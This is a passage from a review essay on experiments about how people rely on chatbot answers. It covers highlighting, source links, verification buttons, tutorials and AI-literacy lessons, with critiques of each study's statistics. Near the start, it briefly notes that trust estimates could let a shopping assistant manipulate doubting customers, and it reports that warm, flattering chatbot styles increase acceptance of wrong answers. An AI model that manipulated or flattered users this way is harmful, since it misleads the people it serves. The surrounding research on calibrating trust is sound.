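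A real product would probably do even worse, because these methods use information about whether each piece of advice was right, which a chatbot provider rarely has. Other clues might help, such as whether users ask for sources or paste whole paragraphs, as in Liu and colleagues' logs. Nobody has shown that these clues reveal trust well enough to decide which argument to display.

Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the trust was misplaced. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time on a novice's questions, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 is reasonable, and 19 of every 20 counter-arguments would be against a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a user's trust with how reliable the system is for that user, which also requires estimating the chatbot's accuracy on that user's questions. They warn that companies could use such estimates to manipulate people. For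 example, a shopping assistant that detected a customer's doubts could respond with better arguments for buying.

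## Highlighting, sources and tools for checking

A subject novice who doubts an answer has to check it, which takes time. Coloured highlighting, links to sources and verification buttons all make it quicker to check a particular claim. Highlighting shows which part of an answer to look up, a link leads to a page that may contain the claim, and a button starts the check with one click.

As a rough rule, a check is worth making if q × d × L is greater than c, where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking a wrong answer leads to the right one, L is the harm from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose a wrong answer would waste an hour, the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a check corrects half of the errors. The check is then worth up to three minutes (0.1 × 0.5 × 60), so a one-minute look at a linked page is worthwhile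 but a five-minute search isn't. If a red mark meant that an answer had a 50% chance of being wrong, a check would be worth up to 15 minutes. Checking probably corrects fewer errors for novices (a lower d), because they may misread a source or trust a bad one, and highlighting and links do little to prevent that.

### Choosing cars with two kinds of search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2023 experiment in which 90 American crowd workers chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants saw two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine that returned links from Bing, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

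The last task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy, 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
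| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People using the language model needed half as much time as people using ordinary search and were about as accurate on the easy tasks. Of the 51 people using the model on the 4Runner task, the 27 who got a wrong answer from it all chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who got the right answer all chose the right one. Over-reliance was 100% and under-reliance zero, though on only one question. Nobody who got a wrong response asked about the figure again, and the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

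Whether the model answered the 4Runner question correctly depended partly on how people asked it. Among people who sent a single query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's wording, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate figures, perhaps because they asked about one measurement at a time.

People using ordinary search often found comparison pages that listed the measurements of both cars, so they could read off the right figures without knowing anything about cars. Many novices wouldn't have this advantage, because few medical or legal questions have a page like that.

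### Red and green numbers

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements in the model's answers. One group saw uncertain measurements in red, another also saw the rest in green, and a third saw plain text. The model was again likely to make a mistake on the last of the three tasks.

On that task, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. Both improvements were statistically significant. Accuracy on the two easy tasks was high in every group, and people didn't rate the coloured answers as significantly less reliable or less pleasant to use.

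The coloured highlighting worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people with highlighting whose first query compared both cars at once, 5 of 24 sent a meaningful follow-up on the second task, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last task, where it was likely to be wrong. Among 19 similar people with plain text, only 2 sent one on either task. A general loss of trust wouldn't explain why people with highlighting checked more on the last task.

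But the experiment made checking unusually effective. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last task, so anyone who asked again would probably get the right figures. The gain in accuracy therefore shows what highlighting can do when checking works. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake or produce arguments for it, as happened to the people in Liu and colleagues' survival quiz who questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer.

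The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. Because the model had the true figures on the easy tasks, correct numbers rarely appeared in red. Bo and colleagues' highlighting also made people reject more of the correct advice, but their participants could only reread the argument, while participants in the car experiment could look up the specific number marked in red.

As in Bo and colleagues' experiment, the colours were based on the model's own probabilities. For a measurement such as 47.2, the colour was red if the probability of "47" was 50% or below, and green if it was higher. Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3 for this experiment because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5 at the time.

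This signal suits a question whose answer is a single number. If the model's training gave it no firm basis for one figure, it will tend to spread the probability over several, so the figure it writes will have a low probability. In an open answer, a word's probability also depends on how many other words would fit. A model might give "speak" a probability of 40% in "speak to a doctor" because "talk" would do equally well, even if the advice is not in doubt. It might also give high probabilities to every word of a conclusion that follows from an earlier mistake.

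For open questions, a tool would need to estimate the reliability of whole claims. It could ask the model the same question several times and check whether the claim recurs, as Srinivasan and Thomason did for science questions, but this misses any error the model repeats. It could also predict what people will need to change. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a programming experiment in which highlighting the code people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model had given a low probability.

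### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Links let people check an answer against something other than the chatbot. Sunnie Kim, who led the experiment on hedged medical answers, tested links in a later study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 American adults eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had chosen the right answer.

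Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
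| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The differences are negative because the questions chosen were ones where people tended to find the wrong answers more plausible from the start. The useful comparison is therefore how each addition changed their agreement.

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). With sources, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just trusting Theta more or less overall.

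The benefit of sources was smaller when the answer also had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do. Adding sources to an explained answer increased agreement with right answers by 1.7 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 5.9 points. By a rough calculation, removing the explanation and leaving only the links would lead to more right answers only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

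Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a linked source, and people opened one on only about 26% of the questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. So people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

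Across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people were correct 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% when they didn't. They spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened one. If opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional correct answer took about nine minutes of extra work. The actual time may be longer, because people chose whether to open a source, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

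People could spot some errors without checking a source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. A person could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about South America. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. However, the contradictions arose naturally on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

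Asking a chatbot follow-up questions seems less useful than checking other sources. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each and then repeat the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Over the whole study, people reached the right answer 11 times despite wrong answers from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source.

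### Citations that don't support the answer

Links may also reassure people who never open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. Since the sources were mostly accurate, many of the ones attached to wrong answers can't have supported those answers. One participant called missing links a "red flag", which implies that they took the presence of links as a good sign.

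These figures are only weak evidence that bad citations increase trust. Some people became more confident because they had read a source and rejected Theta's answer. When a wrong answer already had an explanation, adding sources barely changed the rating of its justification (5.51 without sources, 5.44 with). Most importantly, people accepted fewer wrong answers when there were sources, so any reassurance the sources gave did not increase reliance on errors overall.

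Kim and colleagues didn't separately test links that were broken, irrelevant or at odds with the answer, which a proper comparison would include. They warn that such links could make an answer look better supported than it is. They base this warning on earlier experiments in which meaningless explanations increased people's trust in a system. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that popular AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support.

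A citation can fail because the page doesn't contain the claim or because the page is unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a way to measure both problems by splitting an answer into small claims, comparing each with its cited page, and assessing whether that page is credible. A novice who opens the link and reads carefully may notice that a claim is missing. An unreliable page is harder to recognise, and finding the claim there could make the novice more certain of the error.

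### A button that checks the answer

Clicking a verification button takes less work than opening and reading three pages. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested one with 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article about the experiment).

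The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to press a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to press one. The rest had no way to verify the answer.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by pointing to a common assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A conversational style seems to weaken that assumption, giving people less reason to be suspicious.

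According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fits the weak results for ChatGPT's standing warning. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for a far smaller share of questions, but the two rates are hard to compare because Liao and Sundar's participants had only one answer to check and knew they were testing a new product.

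All the information in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether people who used the button would also have lost trust in true answers. The experiment measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would act on it. To be useful in practice, the button would have to help with claims that the provider can't verify automatically before showing the answer, and its verdicts would sometimes be wrong.

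### A chatbot and a search engine together

Most people can already check a chatbot's answer with a search engine. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and a button that opened Google results for the question. The chatbot's answers appeared automatically with working links, and half of them were right. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

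Many people made an effort to check the chatbot's answers. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. Only 13% neither visited another page nor sent the chatbot a message. But 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. People who check seem to prefer to search for themselves, which may partly explain why people rarely click on chatbots' references.

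People were no more likely to check an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their trust in chatbots mattered much more. With each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of checking a website fell to about a fifteenth. People also checked websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. That belief made them more likely to reject the chatbot's answers, whether wrong or right.

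Visiting more websites did not predict better answers either, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites disagree. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but several sources credit Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous study from 2006. A person who doubted the chatbot's answer of "elephants" could easily find a page that confirmed it. In the car experiment, the measurements were easy to find, and nearly everyone who used ordinary search got the right answer.

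The result also doesn't measure the effect of searching, since people chose how many pages to open. Someone who finds a question confusing may open more pages and still get it wrong.

Yazan and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion to consult a second AI system. They base it on the finding that people who visited other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more than they usually did than on the rest. People who consult several AI tools may already be better at these questions.

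The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03). The estimated effect for right answers was almost the same size (p = 0.057), although Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect for wrong answers was significant. Warmth therefore seems to have made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong.

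### What a novice can do with a source

Using a source involves finding the relevant passage, understanding it, deciding whether the page is reliable, and choosing between pages that disagree. A link makes only the first step easier. Someone who knows nothing about SUVs can still find the length of a 4Runner on a comparison page, but a patient who opens a clinical guideline written for doctors may find the passage and not know whether it applies to their case.

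None of these experiments tested how much subject knowledge people need to use a source, which would require giving the same sources to people who know the subject and people who don't. Kim and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer, so nearly all their participants were novices on them, and the sources in the study were mostly sound. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, studied how well people validate ChatGPT's answers with and without web search results, but they had only 15 participants, too few to compare novices with experts.

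Yazan and colleagues' data provide some indirect evidence, because they asked people how familiar they were with each topic. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of answering correctly were about 36% lower for each standard deviation of extra familiarity. Average familiarity was only about 2 out of 7, so this mostly compares people who knew almost nothing with people who knew slightly more. Knowing a little about a topic may make a wrong answer sound right. But people rated their familiarity after answering, so reading the chatbot's answer may itself have made the topic feel familiar.

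Knowing about AI seemed to help more. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation increase in this rating was associated with about 50% higher odds of a right answer, with no reliable loss when the chatbot was right. People with higher ratings didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. The ratings were self-reported and may partly reflect general ability, so this result can't show that teaching people these terms would protect them.

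Searching online can also mislead novices. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. The experiments used news articles, but people checking a chatbot's false claim could find the same kinds of pages.

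Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study most often said they chose an answer because several sources agreed on it. This rule is sensible for novices because it requires little knowledge of the subject, but it works only if the sources are independent. Chatbots learn from web pages and search them for answers, so a page that agrees with a chatbot's wrong answer may be where the chatbot got it.

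## Tutorials, written guides and training before use

Highlighting and links help people check an answer once they have it. Training could help before then by showing people how often they get such questions right themselves, where an AI system tends to fail, or how to get better answers from it. Researchers have tested all three kinds of training, though often with simpler systems than chatbots.

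### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

People who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Someone who overrates their own reasoning may see little need for advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this.

The 249 participants answered logic questions with four options, then saw which option an "AI" recommended and could change their answer. Unlike chatbot users, they couldn't ask the AI anything, and the researchers had decided in advance which recommendations would be right. Half also saw highlights on the phrases that had weighed most in a model's analysis, but the highlighting made no detectable difference.

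Participants first answered six questions, four of them with correct advice, and estimated how many of their final answers were right. They then answered four more questions, followed by another six, again with correct advice on four. For half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial that showed them the correct answer to each question and, if they had chosen a different one, explained why it was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback.

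The 101 people who overestimated their score on the first six questions relied less on the AI. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with about half the time for everyone else. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can make people rely on it too much, and that misjudging their own can make them rely on it too little. A tutorial about people's own mistakes is therefore mainly a remedy for under-reliance.

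Of the people who took the tutorial, 37 had underrated themselves on the first six questions and 50 had overrated themselves. The table shows how each group did on the six questions before the tutorial and the six after it.

| | Underrated themselves: before | After | Overrated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
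| Relative AI reliance | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves seemed to judge the advice better, while those who had underrated themselves judged it much worse. Only the decline met He and colleagues' strict threshold for significance. They suggest that the underraters either learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI, or lost faith in it after seeing it make mistakes. But either reaction should have made them switch to the AI's answers less often, and their rate of switching barely changed. Trust ratings didn't change either.

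A more likely explanation is regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually high or low score tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing is done in between. Bad luck on the first six questions made people more likely to be classed as overraters, and good luck made them more likely to be classed as underraters.

The published figures suggest luck mattered a great deal. Across the 12 questions before and after the tutorial, people got 56.9% right on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points. By a rough calculation, without any tutorial the underraters would have fallen to about 59% and the overraters would have risen to about 55%. They actually scored 55% and 51%.

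The same problem affects the paper's claim that the tutorial was "highly effective" at correcting people's view of themselves. The average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But this analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error would probably have fallen even without the tutorial.

Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who didn't avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the tutorial at random. On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. He and colleagues think the benefit to one group and the harm to the other cancelled out. To show this, they would need to compare the changes in the table with the changes among overraters and underraters who had no tutorial.

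The tutorial may also have made the AI seem less reliable than it was. The AI's advice was right on two of the four tutorial questions, compared with two thirds of the others. Four questions are too few to show how reliable an adviser is, and they can mislead people if they are badly chosen.

### Short descriptions of where a system fails

People who know their own limits still need to know which of the AI's answers to doubt. He et al. cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a brief lesson on the kinds of data a model handles badly reduced over-reliance on the model for such data. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a one-sentence description of how often the system is right on a particular kind of item.

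The researchers recruited 225 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorting satellite photographs into ten kinds of landscape, and identifying ten species of bird. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answers, and one saw the same answers with descriptions. Again, the AI was not a chatbot. The researchers chose its answers in advance and told participants it was 90% accurate.

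Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one difficult category and one of five from another. For the hotel reviews, the difficult categories were reviews with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For the photographs, one category was clouds and glaciers, and the other was meadows and golf courses. For the birds, one was two species of wren, and the other was two species of woodpecker. A description appeared only beside items in these categories and gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item or how often it confused the two classes.

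| Task | AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | AI alone, compared with no AI | Effect of descriptions on the difficult items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 14 points more accurate (95% interval 6 to 22) | No significant difference | None detected |
| Satellite photographs | No significant difference | No significant difference | None detected |
| Birds | 8 points more accurate (0 to 16) | No significant difference | Better on woodpeckers, none detected on wrens |

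Blanchard and colleagues describe these results as an improvement across three domains, but they found an overall gain in only two, and only compared with having no AI. The comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions is with people who saw only the AI's answers, and it showed no significant difference in overall accuracy in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

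The woodpecker task gives the clearest evidence that describing an AI's mistakes to users can prevent over-reliance. People who saw only the AI's answers identified the birds less accurately than people without AI, so the wrong answers had misled them. People who also read that the AI tended to confuse the two species did about as well as people without AI. They could see the bird themselves, so they only needed a reason to look more carefully.

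People could have gained much more from the descriptions in the hotel review task. Each review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of a certain kind, giving the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. The group with descriptions averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Cabrera and colleagues think these descriptions didn't make it clear enough what to do. A sentence such as "choose the opposite answer for short reviews" might have worked better than a percentage.

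Cabrera and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items because they knew that most of its errors were elsewhere. If so, descriptions would reduce under-reliance too. But on ordinary items in all three tasks, people who had the AI's answers did better than people who didn't, with or without descriptions, and the descriptions brought no significant further gain.

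People may need practice to make use of a description. In the group with descriptions, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each successive hotel review and 0.3 points with each bird. On the reviews, this group started no better than the group that saw the AI's answers alone. The descriptions had no detectable effect on how helpful people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whether they wanted to use it again.

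### What a specific description adds to a general caution

Unlike a general caution, a description divides the answers into groups with different error rates, which helps people decide which ones to check.

In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the AI made eight errors in 30 answers. Suppose someone has time to check ten answers and always judges them correctly. If they know only that the AI sometimes makes mistakes, they have to choose more or less at random and will catch between two and three errors on average. If they check the ten answers with a description, they will catch seven errors and can reasonably accept the other 20 answers, since only one of those is wrong.

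This advantage depends on how well the description separates good answers from bad ones. The researchers designed their AI to be right on 95% of the ordinary items and 30% of the others. If a chatbot is right on 90% of questions about cooking and 80% of questions about law, telling people so will help them only a little, because most of its answers about law will still be right and the description doesn't show which ones are wrong.

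The experiment also showed participants the description beside each item it applied to, which makes it more like a targeted warning than a lesson. Someone who reads a guide before using a chatbot has to remember the relevant sentence days later and recognise that it applies to their question. That is easy when the guide describes something anyone can spot, such as the number of exclamation marks, but a person who can't tell a wren from a sparrow wouldn't know that a warning about wrens applied to the bird in their garden.

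### Why a general chatbot is harder to describe

To describe where a system fails, its makers have to test it on many examples of each kind of item it will be given. This is feasible for a system that identifies ten species of bird, but harder for a general chatbot, which answers questions on any subject, in any wording. Small changes in wording can matter, as they did in the experiment on choosing cars.

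The chatbot's errors may also not fit categories a user would recognise. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of AI's abilities as jagged, meaning that a model may do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. Users therefore can't predict a chatbot's failures from what people find difficult, so a guide can't replace a long list of specific weaknesses with a simple rule such as "be careful with hard questions".

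Any such list would also go out of date. ChatGPT-5.5 could easily answer most of the film questions that a language model from StepFun nearly always got wrong. A reader who learned from an old guide that chatbots get such details wrong would now reject right answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest updating the descriptions with each new version of a system, because an update can introduce failures that users don't expect. But someone would have to test each version before its release, and users would have to read the new description and forget the old one.

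Cabrera and colleagues point out that attempts to fix a known weakness often fail. Developers can't edit a neural network as they would an ordinary program, extra training data may be expensive, and correcting one kind of error can cause others. Describing the weakness could therefore be useful while developers work on a repair. Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that quality testers and subject specialists could write the descriptions, or that users could report failures and vote on which reports to include.

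Broad descriptions of chatbot errors are easier to write and don't need updating every month. OpenAI's help page already lists some, including invented quotations and studies. Such descriptions separate right answers from wrong ones less sharply than the categories in the experiment did, and none of these experiments tested whether they are specific enough to help.

### Consultants who learned to prompt

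Companies can also teach people how to use a chatbot well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants were not novices in the subject, since the tasks resembled their daily work. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on prompt engineering, or how to write requests that get good results from a language model.

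About half of the consultants (373) worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using figures in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer when someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

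The other 385 worked on 18 smaller tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all about developing and selling a new shoe. Performance in the experiment could affect the consultants' annual bonuses, so they had good reason to try hard.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
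| Business case: coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Shoe tasks: quality of the work (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

GPT-4 clearly made consultants worse at the business case. Those who also had the overview did a further 10.6 percentage points worse, but this second difference is uncertain (p = 0.082), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point better to 23 points worse. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the overview did harm and fairly good evidence that it did not make consultants much better at spotting GPT-4's mistake.

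Graders who didn't know which brand was the right choice also gave higher marks for coherence to consultants who had used GPT-4, including those who recommended the wrong brand. A manager reading one of the wrong recommendations would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

### Why instruction might increase reliance

The overview may have led consultants to give GPT-4 more of the work. Those who received it finished the business case almost five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, so someone who left the reading to GPT-4 was likely to miss them. The times fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the overview could have saved time in other ways, such as by helping people get a usable draft in fewer attempts.

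Better prompts could also have made wrong answers more convincing. If the overview taught the consultants to ask for a structured argument, GPT-4 would have written one for the wrong brand. That argument may have persuaded them, as an AI's arguments for wrong answers persuaded Jones and colleagues' participants.

Instruction can also make people more confident in their use of the tool. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 356 crowd workers solved school mathematics problems with a language model. Some first received one of four kinds of guidance: a list of suggestions, examples, questions that made them think about how they would use the model, or advice to solve each problem themselves and then refine the answer with the model. The guidance raised their confidence in using the model, but that confidence dropped significantly once they tried real problems. The consultants probably had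 less chance to discover their overconfidence, because a bad recommendation to an imaginary company has no visible consequences.

On the shoe tasks, the overview led to a small but statistically significant improvement in the quality of the consultants' work (p = 0.014). It may therefore have had the opposite effect to a general warning, making people use GPT-4 more both where it was good and where it was bad. Part of the improvement could have come from better prompts. Knowing how to prompt would help someone who can tell the two kinds of task apart, but the business case was designed so that people couldn't easily do that.

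Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task beyond GPT-4's ability. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and current models might solve the same case. But a lesson on getting good results probably still doesn't, by itself, show people when the results are wrong. A Harvard Business School article about the study recommends training people to exercise judgement instead of outsourcing it, but the experiment did not test that kind of training.

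### Lessons in how AI works

Besides prompting, AI-literacy lessons typically explain how AI systems work, what they do well and where they go wrong. In principle, this suits novices, because someone who knows that a language model predicts likely words has some reason to expect invented quotations. Recent tests show that short lessons can change what people know or say about AI, but there is much less evidence that they help people decide whether to rely on a particular answer.

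*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. However, people who have just spent time learning about AI may rate themselves higher whether or not they understand it better.

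Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The paper suggests this is because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. If so, hearing about the limitations was enough to lower trust, and the extra AI literacy had little further effect. Lower trust could mean that people reject more wrong answers, more right answers, or both.

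*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with a static lesson and tested what people learned about language models and issues such as fairness. Both lessons improved people's answers in some areas, and which one worked better depended on the topic. The test asked about AI in general, so a high score doesn't show that someone would notice a mistake in an answer about their own tax return. Flawed recommendations misled even doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course.

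Studies of school and university students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, with a less encouraging result in its title, "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a student can ask better questions and plan more carefully but still believe a plausible wrong answer.

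Few of these experiments recruited AI novices, the people whom a first lesson would presumably help most. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes an exception, a trial with 60 adults, aged 50 on average, who had little experience with chatbots. They ranked items by their importance for survival in four imaginary emergencies, each time first alone and then after a discussion with GPT-4o. Between the second and third tasks, 32 of them received an AI-literacy lesson. This design measures how people use advice in a real conversation, and the first two tasks show how they behaved before the lesson. But the groups are so small that a simple comparison between them would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

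It is also unclear how long any benefit would last. He et al., Cabrera et al., and Dell'Acqua et al. all measured people's decisions in the same experiment as the instruction. A lesson could work for an hour but have no effect a month later, when the user is busy and has had many good answers since. To test for lasting benefit, researchers would have to bring people back after some weeks and give them new questions, preferably with a newer model, since they may be using one by then.

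### Written manuals

There is no known randomised trial of a written manual for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. One may exist, because researchers publish quickly in this area and describe similar materials under many names, including "onboarding", "guidance" and "literacy intervention". For now, the case for manuals relies on experiments with other kinds of instruction.

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues is probably the closest test of a written manual, because it gave people short lists of suggestions for using a language model. People who had any of the four kinds of guidance did not perform significantly differently from people who had none. But the guidance was about solving mathematics problems, and the experiment measured how well people did with the model's help, without separating cases where its advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Reading a chatbot tutor's full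 instructions didn't detectably improve students' marks either.

A manual can prevent an error only if users read it, remember the relevant warning when they need it, and recognise that it applies to their question. If half of the remaining users failed at each step, only one in eight would act on the warning. These proportions are invented, but they show why a description that worked when shown beside the answer might do very little in a manual. People who already feel competent may not read the manual at all, just as most of Khurana and colleagues' participants ignored the advice on prompting.

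*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a version of the position paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, proposes reports that tell the public what behaviour to expect from a model. It notes that benchmark scores mean little to most people, since few know what a score of 85% implies for their own questions. It also suggests correcting misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation accurately describes how it reached its answer. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

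A manual would be easiest to write and test for a chatbot with a narrow job. An airline could test its chatbot on a few thousand real customer questions, find that it often gets refunds wrong but rarely baggage limits, and tell customers so. It could also show the warning only when someone asks about a refund, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their descriptions, so customers would have nothing to remember. But once the airline knew this, it might do better to have its staff answer questions about refunds.
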